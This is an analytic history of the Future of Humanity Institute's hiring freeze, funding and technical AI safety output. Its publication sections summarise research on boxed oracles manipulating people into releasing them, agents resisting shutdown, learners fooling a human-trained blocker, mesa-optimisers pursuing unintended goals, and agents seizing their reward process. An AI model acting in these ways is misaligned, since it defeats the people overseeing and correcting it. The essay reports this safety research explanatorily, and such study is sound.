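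One objection is that Sandberg's 30% describes people at the moment of hiring, but the calculation applies it to people already in post. People who receive extensions stay longer, as Armstrong, Drexler, Ord and Sandberg himself did, so they make up a larger share of current staff than of everyone ever hired. Suppose that seven in ten recruits stay for two and a half years and the other three stay for seven and a half. An institute that maintains a staff of 40 then hires ten people a year, and more than half of its staff at any time are long-stayers. If it stops hiring, 25 people remain after 18 months and 15 after 30 months. The decline is a little slower, but the overall pattern is the same.

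The assumption that contracts end at an even rate probably errs in the other direction, because FHI had expanded quickly after 2018 and many people had started at about the same time. The clearest case is the research scholars programme, which offered two-year posts, opened in 2018 and could not take anyone new after late 2020. It would have emptied by late 2022 even if nobody had resigned early. That alone could account for much of the loss of junior researchers that Sandberg describes.

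### Headcount in June 2022

FHI's headcount in June 2022 was back at its 2017 level, but Ough gives no number for either year, which limits the comparison. The calculation predicts 19 to 26 people for that month, but it has to allow for the governance team, which left as a group in 2021.

The size of that team when it left is unclear. A photograph from its launch in 2017 shows nine people, including Bostrom and an administrator, and it later became FHI's largest team. If eight to twelve of the 40 staff belonged to it, the other 28 to 32 were subject to contract expiry, and 13 to 21 of them would still have been there in June 2022. If FHI had about that many people then, expiring contracts and one spin-out explain the whole fall. A much higher figure would mean that the negotiated exceptions to the freeze let in a fair number of new people or that FHI extended more contracts than usual, while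 a much lower one would mean that people were leaving early.

The absolute headcount is missing, but there is reason to expect that it returned to about its 2017 level. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that it grew by a third in 2016, before the governance programme began and before the big 2018 award. Much of the later growth came from the governance team, which dates from 2017, and the scholars' programme, which dates from 2018. Without them, FHI would be back to roughly its 2017 size even if every older researcher had stayed. The fall in headcount is good evidence that the freeze shrank the institute but very little evidence of what happened to the technical group, which was older than either programme.

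Of the three people who probably made up the technical staff in 2018, only Drexler was clearly still in post in June 2022. Assuming contracts of two and a half years, each person had a 58% chance of remaining after 18 months, and the chance that at most one of the three remained was about 38%. If each of them, as an established researcher, instead had an 80% chance of staying, that figure falls to about 10%. Ordinary turnover, perhaps with some bad luck, could therefore explain the loss of two of the three without anyone being pushed out, but it can't explain the lack of successors.

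### Money that FHI could not spend

Grant records show that FHI was not short of money, so a shortage does not explain the lack of successors. By Sandberg's figures, the Oxford Martin School, the reinsurer Amlin and private donors together gave FHI about £4.2 million from 2005 to 2016, not counting the large research grants it won in 2015. The 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy added £1,620,452. According to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna paid the grant, FHI planned to use it mainly to build up its reserves and make new hires.

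Open Philanthropy put its 2018 award at up to £13,428,434 over three years, slightly above the £13.3 million in Sandberg's report. That is about £4.5 million a year. Assuming a post cost £100,000 a year with overheads, the award alone could have paid for about 45 people, more than FHI employed at its peak.

Open Philanthropy committed $12,250,810 of the award and made the remainder "conditional on successful hiring". At exchange rates between $1.22 and $1.31 to the pound, the committed sum was worth between £9.4 million and £10 million, so roughly a quarter to a third of the award still depended on FHI's hiring. Good Ventures recorded changes to the amounts in November 2018, June 2019 and September 2019, which may be when the funder released more. Beckstead, the former FHI fellow, had investigated the award for the funder and had seen from the inside how FHI made appointments. Such a condition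 is also a normal precaution when a small institute receives a large sum, so it is weak evidence that anyone foresaw trouble.

The timing is better evidence. The three years ran from July 2018 to July 2021, and by November 2020 about 28 of the 36 months had passed. If FHI had spent evenly, 78% of the money would have been gone by then, leaving at most about £3 million for the freeze to block. If spending had instead risen steadily from zero, which is more realistic for an institute that is still recruiting, about 60% would have been gone, leaving £5.3 million. The freeze would not have blocked all of that, because existing staff still drew their salaries. Sandberg doesn't say how much was unspent, but the freeze alone could hardly explain a sum much above £5 million.

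Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and "the subsequent hiring freezes", which also indicates that the capacity problem came first. FHI therefore could not hire as fast as its money allowed for at least part of the two years before the freeze.

According to Good Ventures, the largest parts of the 2018 award went to Cotton-Barratt's training programme and to recruiting and retaining people in biosecurity and AI governance. The award was also meant to support work on risks from advanced AI, and FHI advertised for technical researchers that year, but most of the unspent millions were probably not set aside for technical posts. Among the researchers whose dates are known, only Hammond joined the technical side between the award and the freeze. FHI had money and permission to hire for more than two years, but its technical group hardly grew. Without the freeze,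 the group would therefore most likely have stayed about the same size, with some new members. For it to become much larger, FHI would also have had to change its priorities, or the Faculty would have had to change its rules on senior appointments.

### Grants after 2018

Open Philanthropy records that it made two further grants totalling £1,298,023 for hiring future research scholars. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* lists a February 2020 grant of $939,263 for doctoral students. Good Ventures noted that the amount of the doctoral grant changed in October 2020, close to when the freeze began.

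The doctoral funding matters more for technical research than its size suggests, because doctoral students could have continued FHI's technical work almost until the closure. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four years, so a student who began in autumn 2020 would have worked until 2023 or 2024. Ough describes the freeze as covering new staff and new research scholars, and he doesn't mention doctoral students. Doctoral students who did technical work would mostly have had supervisors in other departments.

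The largest grant of the freeze years, which Open Philanthropy lists as $3,121,861 for "Research Scholars Programs (2021)", is harder to explain, because FHI could not take on new scholars and had not spent a large part of an earlier award. Open Philanthropy may have expected the Faculty to relent, or the money may have paid for people already in the programme. Either way, Open Philanthropy was still willing to put millions into FHI's junior posts in about 2021, so a loss of interest from its funder does not explain why the programme shrank.

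By November 2021, some of FHI's funding was bypassing the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*, a copy of the funder's record, lists $400,000 for FHI's running costs, paid through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity separate from the university. Such a payment could buy administrative help without passing through the Faculty's accounts, but it could not give anyone an Oxford contract. Outside funders could therefore get around the fundraising freeze much more easily than the hiring freeze.

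### The forecasting project

During the pandemic, Kulveit's team ran the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which gave tailored advice to officials in several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Staff, funding and a plan were available to expand it worldwide, but the expansion never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept.

Ough reports that part of the money was for outside software engineers and not for staff, so even a complete exemption from the hiring freeze might not have rescued the plan. The refusal probably also came before the freeze, so, like the unspent part of the 2018 award, it suggests that FHI's difficulty was getting money through the university, in a year when donors were keen to help.

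Although the project was not AI safety research, technical safety work was moving toward experiments on machine learning systems, which would have met the same obstacle. Such experiments need engineers and computing power as well as researchers, and an institute that struggled to pay outside programmers in a pandemic was badly placed to run them. Evans's experiments needed more than Armstrong's theoretical work or Drexler's reports, which required little beyond a salary and an office. Of the three, only Evans already had a second employer.

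### New work during the freeze

FHI started new work after 2020. Robert Long led the programme on AI sentience, which FHI called digital minds, and later co-authored a report on how to judge whether an AI system is conscious. Sandberg's project on the limits of civilisation, Grand Futures, also dates from these years. In August 2021 the institute received $30,000 to survey economists on how likely a large rise in global growth was, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*. In 2023 FHI and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop in Oxford on copying brains into software.

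FHI could do all of these with existing staff or small sums. Sandberg doesn't say when Long arrived or on what terms, so he may have been appointed during one of the negotiated thaws, or he may already have been at FHI and taken up a new subject. Only a new appointment would show that the institute could still recruit a researcher to lead a project. The list has no new programme in technical AI safety. The other projects suggest that FHI could start a new subject when someone already there wanted to lead it, and by 2022 two of the three people most likely to lead a technical programme had left.

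The institute could also have brought in visitors, who would not have needed the contracts that the Faculty had stopped issuing. Its undated vacancies page, *Open Positions at FHI*, described an AI Alignment Fellowship for people who wanted to spend three months or more on the theory or design of AI that does what people intend. But a visitor needs a host who works on the subject, and Drexler is the only senior technical researcher known to have remained after Armstrong and Evans left.

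## Publications, line by line

Judging by staff records, FHI's technical group was almost empty by mid-2022, but its publication record is less clear-cut. Some research lines had already finished when the freeze began, and others started during it. Several of the later papers came from people who may never have been employees.

Most of the evidence is in two lists. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) kept a list of publications on its old website, and the newest entries date from 2021. FHI's later page, *Archived Papers*, has every numbered technical report from 2008 to 2024. FHI claimed the papers on both lists as its own, though often only one of several authors had any connection with it.

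### Keeping an AI in a box

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom began the work on oracles, AIs that only answer questions, with *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Even with no robots to control and no internet connection, an oracle could do harm because people act on its answers. If it had goals of its own, it could word its answers so that readers did what it wanted, perhaps including letting it out. The paper covers ways of restricting an oracle physically and ways of shaping its motives, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

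Drexler's 2015 technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed using powerful AI to find learning algorithms so compact that they couldn't hold much knowledge of the world, and then teaching them only what a particular job requires. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how much information something contains.

Armstrong returned to oracles in 2017 with Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which is missing from FHI's list. In one of their designs, the oracle writes an answer and a random device occasionally destroys it before anyone reads it. When that happens, an automatic system later scores the oracle by comparing its answer with what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best policy is to predict accurately what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. This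 works for next month's rainfall, but it is little use for a question whose answer no machine can check or one that depends on how people react to the answer.

The last paper on confinement in FHI's list is *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator. It tries to maximise only its score in the current session, which ends if the operator opens the door, so power over the outside world would come too late to help it. They proved that such an agent would eventually stop seeking that power, but they proved little about how it behaves early on. The agent is also idealised and would take far too much computing power to run. Armstrong had mostly finished his research on oracles three years before the freeze, and Cohen had taken up the problem with different tools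 and mostly with co-authors outside Oxford.

### Agents that accept being switched off

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Armstrong's report *Utility Indifference* (2010) offered a way to remove the reason by compensating the agent. Suppose N is the agent's score for its ordinary task and S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives N if nobody presses the off button, and S + c if somebody does, where

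c = E(N | no press) − E(S | press)

and E means the score that the agent expects. If it expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, c is 8, and the agent expects 10 either way. It has no reason to guard the button.

Unfortunately, an indifferent agent also has no reason to make even a small sacrifice to keep the button working, and it might build other machines without one. Armstrong worked through this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They listed what a good solution would have to do but did not find one that did all of it.

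Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong solved a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A robot might get more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors, but its owner stops it whenever it goes out in the rain. The robot may come to predict little reward from going outside and stay in even in good weather, so the interruptions have changed what it learns to do.

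Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates an action's value by adding the reward it received to the value of the best action available next. If a person forces the agent's next action, that action doesn't enter the sum. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even a forced one, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning was already safe in this sense and that a small change would make Sarsa safe too. They didn't rule out the original worry, that a clever agent would disable the button.

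Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) is the last paper on this subject in FHI's list. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a proposal from Berkeley in which a robot is uncertain what its owner wants. An order to stop gives the robot evidence of the owner's wishes, and so a reason to obey. Carey constructed cases in which the robot had no such reason because programmers had made a mistake in its list of possible wishes. He argued for systems that would stop as long as one small, checked component worked, even if the rest contained errors.

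This line of work ran for eight years and ended, at least in FHI's listed papers, two years before the freeze. Others kept working on the problem. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), which surveyed the groups doing technical safety research that summer, lists corrigibility among MIRI's concerns but not FHI's.

### Learning what people want

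Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose more or less what is best for them. Someone who means to eat at a vegetarian café but gives in when passing a doughnut shop would then count as preferring doughnuts. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), which followed a 2015 workshop paper, Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used a model that allowed for false beliefs and the pull of immediate pleasure, so it could infer that the person preferred the café and was tempted. They also asked people to judge the same behaviour, who likewise explained some choices as mistakes or lapses.

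Armstrong and Sören Mindermann then showed that this approach has a limit, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Suppose a person's behaviour is the product of two unknowns, what they want and how well they pursue it. A man who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that at least three absurd explanations always fit the evidence perfectly:

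- The person is completely rational and wants to do exactly what they did.
- The person is completely anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and wants the opposite of what they did.
- The person wants nothing, and their behaviour has no connection with any preference.

More data can't eliminate any of these explanations, since all three reproduce every action. Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, may select a wrong one. Each absurd explanation is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while the true one has to describe the person's preferences and biases separately. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about people that observation can't provide.

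The practical importance of this is less clear. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley reported in 2019 that an algorithm could learn biases and preferences together if it assumed people are close to rational, though they tested this only in small artificial worlds. Armstrong worked that year on a research agenda for building the missing assumptions from how people mentally represent choices.

Armstrong also worked on a separate danger, which he had first described in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). A system that learns its goal while it acts may steer the learning toward a goal that is easy to achieve. For example, if it can choose whom to ask, it may ask the person whose wishes are easiest to satisfy. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), which he wrote with Jan Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg, sets out conditions under which an agent can't do this.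 FHI's list doesn't include the paper, and all three of his co-authors worked at DeepMind.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an AI that copies a human teacher instead of pursuing a goal. The AI keeps several models of the teacher that fit what it has seen so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose two models remain, one giving 0.6 to the teacher turning left and 0.4 to turning right, and the other giving 0.5 to each. The AI then turns left 50% of the time, turns right 40% of the time, and asks the teacher the remaining 10%. As evidence accumulates, the models agree more and the AI asks less often. The AI never takes an action to which even one plausible model gives zero probability. This protection depends on a correct model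 being among those the AI still considers plausible.

Armstrong took his part of this work to his company, Aligned AI. Thomas and Eli, who thought the company had two to five researchers, described its first test problem. An image classifier learns from photographs in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. It can't determine from the photographs alone whether to classify by animal or by background. Armstrong planned to generate all the rules that fit the training examples and then choose a safe one. As in the 2018 problem about human behaviour, the evidence fits several explanations, and something else has to decide between them. Thomas liked the aim but couldn't see how to apply the method to the way companies train large neural networks.

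### Human oversight during training

Learning by trial and error is a problem when an error could kill someone. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by David Abel, John Salvatier, Stuhlmüller and Evans, describes a way to put a person between the learning system and the world. The person can change or block what passes between the two without knowing how the system works inside.

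William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans tested a version of this in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an AI learning to play Atari video games for about four hours and blocked any move that would cause a disaster. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of the training. When the disasters were easy to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them and the AI still learned to play. It missed some of the more complicated disasters, and the AI found situations that fooled the blocker. The researchers also estimated how much human labour harder tasks would need, and concluded that the method wouldn't scale.

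Evans and Sebastian Schulze later studied an agent that incurs a penalty each time it checks its reward, a simple model of expensive human feedback. The last listed paper, *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Zachary Kenton, Angelos Filos, Yarin Gal and Evans, found that agents that behaved perfectly in their training environments could still fail dangerously in new ones. A blocker reduced the number of disasters in a simple grid world but made little difference in a more complex game.

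FHI published nothing more of this kind, even though it still had Evans, money and permission to hire. Similar research was growing elsewhere. According to Thomas and Eli, Leike was in charge of safety research at OpenAI by 2022 and saw the core difficulty as supervising AI systems whose actions people can't evaluate. They also described supervision as the main concern of Ought, Evans's second employer. As the technology changed, the research questions moved from how to block moves in a game to how to judge long pieces of work by a language model. The freeze can't have ended this line of research, but it may have kept FHI from joining the newer version of it.

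### Causal diagrams of incentives

Carey's main project at FHI was a method for working out, before an AI system is built, what it will have reason to do. The researcher draws a causal diagram with nodes for the system's decision, its score and each relevant fact, and arrows that show what affects what. If a path of arrows runs from the decision through some fact X to the score, the system can raise its score by changing X, which is called an instrumental control incentive.

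A system that chooses which articles to show people and is scored on clicks has an incentive to manipulate readers' opinions, because the articles affect their opinions and their opinions affect how often they click. A possible fix is to train a separate model on readers' existing opinions and score the system on the clicks that model predicts. Readers' opinions may still change, but the system gains nothing by changing them because its choices can't affect the opinions represented in the model.

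Carey, Eric Langlois, Tom Everitt and Legg introduced these ideas in *The Incentives That Shape Behaviour* at a workshop in early 2020. With Pedro Ortega, they proved the main results in *Agent Incentives* (2021). For a diagram with one decision, rules about its arrows are enough to tell which incentives are possible, whatever the exact numbers. The results also cover another kind of incentive, which exists when the system's best decision depends on some fact. Such an incentive can reveal unfairness, for example if the best policy for a university admissions system would change with an applicant's race. The method depends on an accurate diagram, and a diagram of a real-world system may leave out an important path.

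Hammond extended the approach to several agents with James Fox, Everitt, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge, in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). Drawing a game as a diagram lets you divide it into smaller games and analyse those separately, which helps to exclude outcomes that depend on a threat a player would have no reason to carry out. Abate and Wooldridge are professors of computer science at Oxford, which would fit Hammond being a doctoral student in their department.

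In 2022 Thomas and Eli described the causal incentives group, a joint project of FHI and DeepMind, as FHI's main technical research. They thought it had about three people and started in 2021, although Carey's first paper on the subject came out in 2020. Thomas said he hadn't read the research in depth, and he doubted that causality was the best basis for theoretical alignment work.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox, Everitt, Carey, Abate and Wooldridge, 2023) combines the causal questions of the earlier papers, such as what would happen if someone changed a fact, with the analysis of games. The paper is the best evidence that a technical research line with FHI members continued in Oxford after 2022. But the collaboration would have been possible without FHI, because Everitt worked for DeepMind and Oxford's computer science department employed Abate and Wooldridge.

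### From AI services to shared knowledge

Safety researchers have discussed Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at greater length than any of FHI's other numbered reports. His case for AI services starts from how companies already develop software, for tasks with an end, such as translating a document or designing a part. Drexler expected that developers could automate AI improvement in the same way, as a set of tasks, without creating an agent that wanted to improve itself. People could then use some of these services to check or control others.

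The usual objection is that a single general system may do better than a collection of specialised ones, and that customers want agents that can carry out long projects without supervision. Drexler claimed only that people could have most of the benefits of agents without building them, which is compatible with companies building them anyway.

Drexler continued to publish on AI after the freeze began. The institute's archive has two of his papers from 2021, *Language for Intelligent Machines: A Prospectus* and a long technical report, *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines*. QNR stands for quasilinguistic neural representation. Today's language models store knowledge in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Drexler proposed that AI systems should also store knowledge in a network of linked expressions, structured like language but with words replaced by the strings of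 numbers that neural networks use. Many systems could then read, correct and add to the same network.

This report addresses a different question from the 2019 report, though both are about how to organise AI out of separate parts. It is the only numbered report on technical AI after 2019. FHI issued three numbered reports in 2022, one on forecasting existential risk and two on happiness.

### Truthful language models

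The newest line of research began during the freeze, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in September 2021. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a model trained on many internet discussions may answer that it causes arthritis.

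The best model tested on TruthfulQA gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most tests. This makes sense if a model is learning to imitate what people write, since a better imitator also reproduces popular mistakes more faithfully. The questions were picked because an early model tended to get them wrong, so the score is not an estimate of how often models say false things in ordinary use. Hilton worked at OpenAI when the test appeared.

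A month later Evans, Cotton-Barratt and several others published *Truthful AI*, a long report on what standards such systems should meet. They proposed judging an AI by whether its statements are true, or at least not negligently false, rather than by its sincerity, which is hard to define for a machine. Thomas and Eli treated this as a research direction separate from FHI, with about ten people and one project. Cotton-Barratt told them the work was meant to make society better at dealing with difficult problems, including alignment, and not to solve the hard part of alignment itself.

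In 2022, Evans and his co-authors Lin and Hilton followed TruthfulQA with a paper on teaching models to state their confidence. His later work at his own non-profit, Truthful AI, included *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), written with Jan Betley and others. They trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. That research needed paid engineers and access to large models, and it took place outside the university.

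### Papers per year

The table counts papers on FHI's publications list that are about ways to make an AI system safe or to build one so that it is easier to control. It leaves out forecasts, surveys, philosophy, governance and general research on reinforcement learning. Each paper counts once, under the year on the list, or under the year of the conference or report if the list has no year. The last column has other technical papers by people connected with FHI, and it is certainly incomplete.

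| Year | Papers on FHI's list | Subjects | Other known papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | Preferences of inconsistent people; safe interruption | – |
| 2017 | 2 | Human oversight (both) | Oracles |
| 2018 | 4 | Occam's razor; considered judgements; paying for rewards; CIRL | – |
| 2019 | 4 | AI services; new environments; quantilization; learned optimisation | – |
| 2020 | 3 | Incentives; unambitious agents; debate | *Pitfalls*; two by Cohen and Hutter |
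| 2021 | 4 | Incentives; games; imitation; QNRs | TruthfulQA; *Truthful AI* |
| 2022 | 0 | – | Expressing uncertainty; one by Cohen |
| 2023 | 0 | – | Causality in games |
| 2024 | 0 | – | – |

Three of the listed papers belong to none of the seven lines. Carey's paper on quantilization (2019) tested a way to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its score. The system picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a human might take, instead of choosing the action with the highest score. This often helped, but sometimes did worse than copying people. Carey and Vojtěch Kovařík studied debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They showed that in the simplest version, a debate long enough to cover everything will reach the truth, but a debate just one step shorter can go badly wrong. Some more realistic kinds of debate do better.

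*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, describes how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. It became one of the most influential papers on the list. Hubinger was not at FHI, and the paper is on the list because of his co-authors. Two of them, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, appear with Leike in Sandberg's photograph of the 2018 safety discussion.

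The list has twelve technical papers from 2016 to 2019, an average of three a year, and seven from 2020 and 2021, an average of three and a half. Counting the general papers on reinforcement learning would raise 2016, 2017 and 2019 to five each, making the later years look slightly worse by comparison. Either way, the numbers are too small to show a trend, and they certainly don't show a collapse in 2020.

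The authors changed much more than the number of papers did. Evans is on six of the twelve papers from before 2020 and Armstrong is on two, but neither is on any of the seven from 2020 and 2021. Carey is on three of those seven, Cohen on two, and Hammond and Drexler on one each. At least some of Carey, Cohen and Hammond were probably doctoral students, whom the freeze didn't cover, so student papers could have continued for a few years after the senior posts ended.

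### When the research behind the papers happened

Papers can be published years after the research in them was done. FHI issued Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* as a technical report in 2013, and it appeared in a journal in 2016. The well-known survey of when experts expected AI to outperform people is dated 2017 on FHI's own list and 2018 in Sandberg's history, because he cites the journal version. Going by journal dates alone could make a research group look active for several years after it had stopped working.

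*Agent Incentives* and Hammond's paper on games appeared at conferences in the first half of 2021. Submissions to such conferences are due several months in advance, so most of that work probably took place before or around the start of the freeze. Cohen's paper on imitation came out in February. Drexler's report, TruthfulQA and *Truthful AI* came out later in the year and are better evidence of research under the freeze, though they too relied on people FHI had recruited before it. *Truthful AI* appeared two months after Cotton-Barratt resigned, so his name on it doesn't mean he still worked at the institute.

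Author affiliations can overstate or understate FHI's part in a paper. Leike co-wrote a 2021 governance paper on FHI's list, but he had left the institute years before, and the paper is there only because of his co-authors' posts. Research associates and doctoral students could go on naming FHI long after they had stopped taking part in its daily life. Other authors could give only "University of Oxford" or a department as their address, and a search for the institute's name would miss their papers.

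Sandberg says FHI's staff lost the ability to update the website in 2022, which partly explains why the rows for 2022 to 2024 are empty. The list also omits TruthfulQA, from September 2021, which suggests that it was already out of date. We therefore can't infer from the empty rows whether FHI published anything in its last two years.

The archive of numbered reports doesn't have this problem, because former staff compiled it for a new website and included a report from 2024. It has no technical safety report after Drexler's. However, FHI used the series for papers that were too short, too technical or too unusual for a journal, so a conference paper on causal incentives wouldn't be in it. In the part of his history on AI risk, Sandberg cites no paper from after 2019 on making AI safe. But he leaves out the causal incentives papers of 2020 and 2021 and TruthfulQA, so his silence about 2022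 and 2023 is weak evidence.

### Checking the lists from outside

Thomas and Eli had no reason to make FHI look better or worse than it was. They spent about 75 hours on their survey and published it as their own best understanding, which the groups had not endorsed. They put FHI's total size at about 20, with a question mark. That is close to the 13 to 21 people who would have remained by June 2022 after contracts expired and the governance team left. Their number might include doctoral students or associates, so it is only a rough check, but it would have been hard to mistake a much smaller institute for one of 20.

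About three of those 20 were in the causal group, and Thomas knew of no other main technical project at FHI. He may have missed one, since he and Eli said they were unfamiliar with most academic work on alignment. For example, they don't mention the work of Drexler, who was still there. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, an Oxford engineering professor, also published an argument in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of the process that gives it rewards.

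The survey has separate entries for Aligned AI and Truthful AI. So by the summer of 2022, an outsider saw FHI's technical research as three efforts and placed only one of them, the smallest or nearly the smallest, at the institute.

### Which lines the freeze could have affected

| Research line | First paper | Last paper on FHI's lists | Position when the freeze began | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
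| Oracles and confinement | 2012 | 2020 | Armstrong finished; Cohen active | Cohen publishes with Hutter and Osborne in 2022 |
| Indifference, corrigibility, interruption | 2010 | 2018 | Finished at FHI | Continues at MIRI |
| Learning preferences | 2015 | 2021 | Active | Armstrong takes his part to Aligned AI in 2022 |
| Human oversight | 2017 | 2019 | Finished at FHI | Continues in a new form at OpenAI and Ought |
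| Causal incentives | 2020 | 2021 | Recently started | Joint group with DeepMind; papers until at least 2023 |
| AI services | 2019 | 2021 | Drexler moving to a related subject | Drexler stays until 2024 |
| Truthful models | 2021 | Not listed | Not yet started | Evans continues in California |

The freeze came too late to have ended FHI's work on indifference and human oversight. FHI's last paper on each was already at least a year old, and research on both continued at other organisations. Sandberg describes something like this as a deliberate policy for the whole institute, which was to find a neglected question, show that progress was possible, then let others take over once the field was established. Corrigibility fits that description fairly well, but human oversight fits it less well because it became one of the largest subjects in AI safety just as FHI stopped publishing on it.

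The two lines of research that left Oxford during the freeze were learning preferences and truthful models. Both were producing new results at the time, and both left with the researcher who led them. They are the most likely to have been damaged by the freeze, although the researchers might have wanted start-up money or engineers that FHI couldn't have offered under any rules.

Causal incentives is the line of research that lasted. It began shortly before the freeze, grew into a group during it, and was still producing papers in 2023. It needed little that the Faculty controlled, because the work was mathematical, one of its leaders was paid by DeepMind, and two of its senior authors had permanent posts in another department. Drexler also stayed to the end, but he worked alone and has no listed technical paper after 2021.

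## Comparison with other groups

Armstrong and Evans left FHI in years that had both the hiring freeze and a boom in AI jobs, so FHI's record alone can't separate the effects of the two events. Other groups went through the boom without a freeze, and one FHI team left the university partway through.

### The governance team outside Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the closest case to a natural experiment. When it became independent of Oxford in 2021, the main change was that the university no longer controlled its hiring and accounts. Much the same people kept working on the same subject, with the same main funder and offices in the same building as FHI.

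Sandberg's explanation, that the team left to escape the Faculty's restrictions, is incomplete. When GovAI announced the move, it named a different trigger. DeepMind had a senior role for Dafoe, and the university said that he could not hold both appointments and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his holding both. GovAI mentioned lower administrative overhead only as background. The group had already considered setting up a non-profit, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The announcement does not mention a hiring freeze.

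The announcement was probably diplomatic, though. Several of the people who meant to join the new organisation were still at FHI and needed the university's approval to take part, so it was a bad time to complain. Sandberg wrote three years later, when FHI had nothing left to protect. Most likely, a company lab attracted one person and the university's rules turned his move into the departure of a team. Oxford doesn't object to every such tie. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Allan Dafoe* lists him as a visiting fellow while he works as a director at Google DeepMind, but a visiting fellow doesn't run a research centre.

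GovAI's separation from FHI was also incomplete when it relaunched as a non-profit. Its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI and head of FHI's AI governance team. GovAI's core team had ten members, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, and GovAI expected most of its collaborators to have other employers. Fewer than ten people may therefore have left FHI's payroll. If only five did, contract expiry alone would have left FHI with about 17 to 23 people in June 2022, which still fits Thomas and Eli's estimate.

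GovAI raised money easily once it was independent of Oxford. Garfinkel reported that it raised $3.8 million during 2021, the year the university barred FHI from fundraising. Nearly $3 million of the money GovAI had received by July 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, was GovAI's fiscal sponsor, handling legal and financial administration while it got started. At the end of 2021 GovAI had about $3.5 million in cash and expected it to last two to three years, which implies spending $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year. That is far less than the £4.5 million a year that FHI's 2018 award could have provided.

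Garfinkel wrote that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running its programmes. GovAI was advertising for research fellows and a chief of staff at a time when FHI could appoint people only by negotiating exceptions. It was therefore free to grow, but Garfinkel gave no headcount, so his report doesn't show how much it did. He also listed many publications from 2021 onwards, but the team must have started many of them at Oxford.

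Like FHI's grant records, the spin-out points to the restrictions rather than a shortage of donors. It is weaker evidence about the technical researchers. GovAI could continue after its director left for a company because Garfinkel, who had worked with him for five years, could take over, and because it had separate people for policy, strategy and operations. Nobody at FHI was similarly placed to take over from Armstrong or Evans.

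### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same Faculty as FHI and shared a funder with it. The institute used philosophy and economics, and later psychology, to study how people can do the most good. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, the institute began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors.

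In its review of the year from late 2020 to late 2021, the Global Priorities Institute wrote that it had "continuously grown" since its first hires in 2018 and now had 15 full-time researchers. Some of the 15 may have accepted their offers before the Faculty froze FHI's hiring, but "continuously grown" would be an odd description of a year without appointments. The freeze on FHI was therefore very unlikely to be a Faculty-wide rule, and a university-wide pandemic rule can't have blocked all recruitment through 2021.

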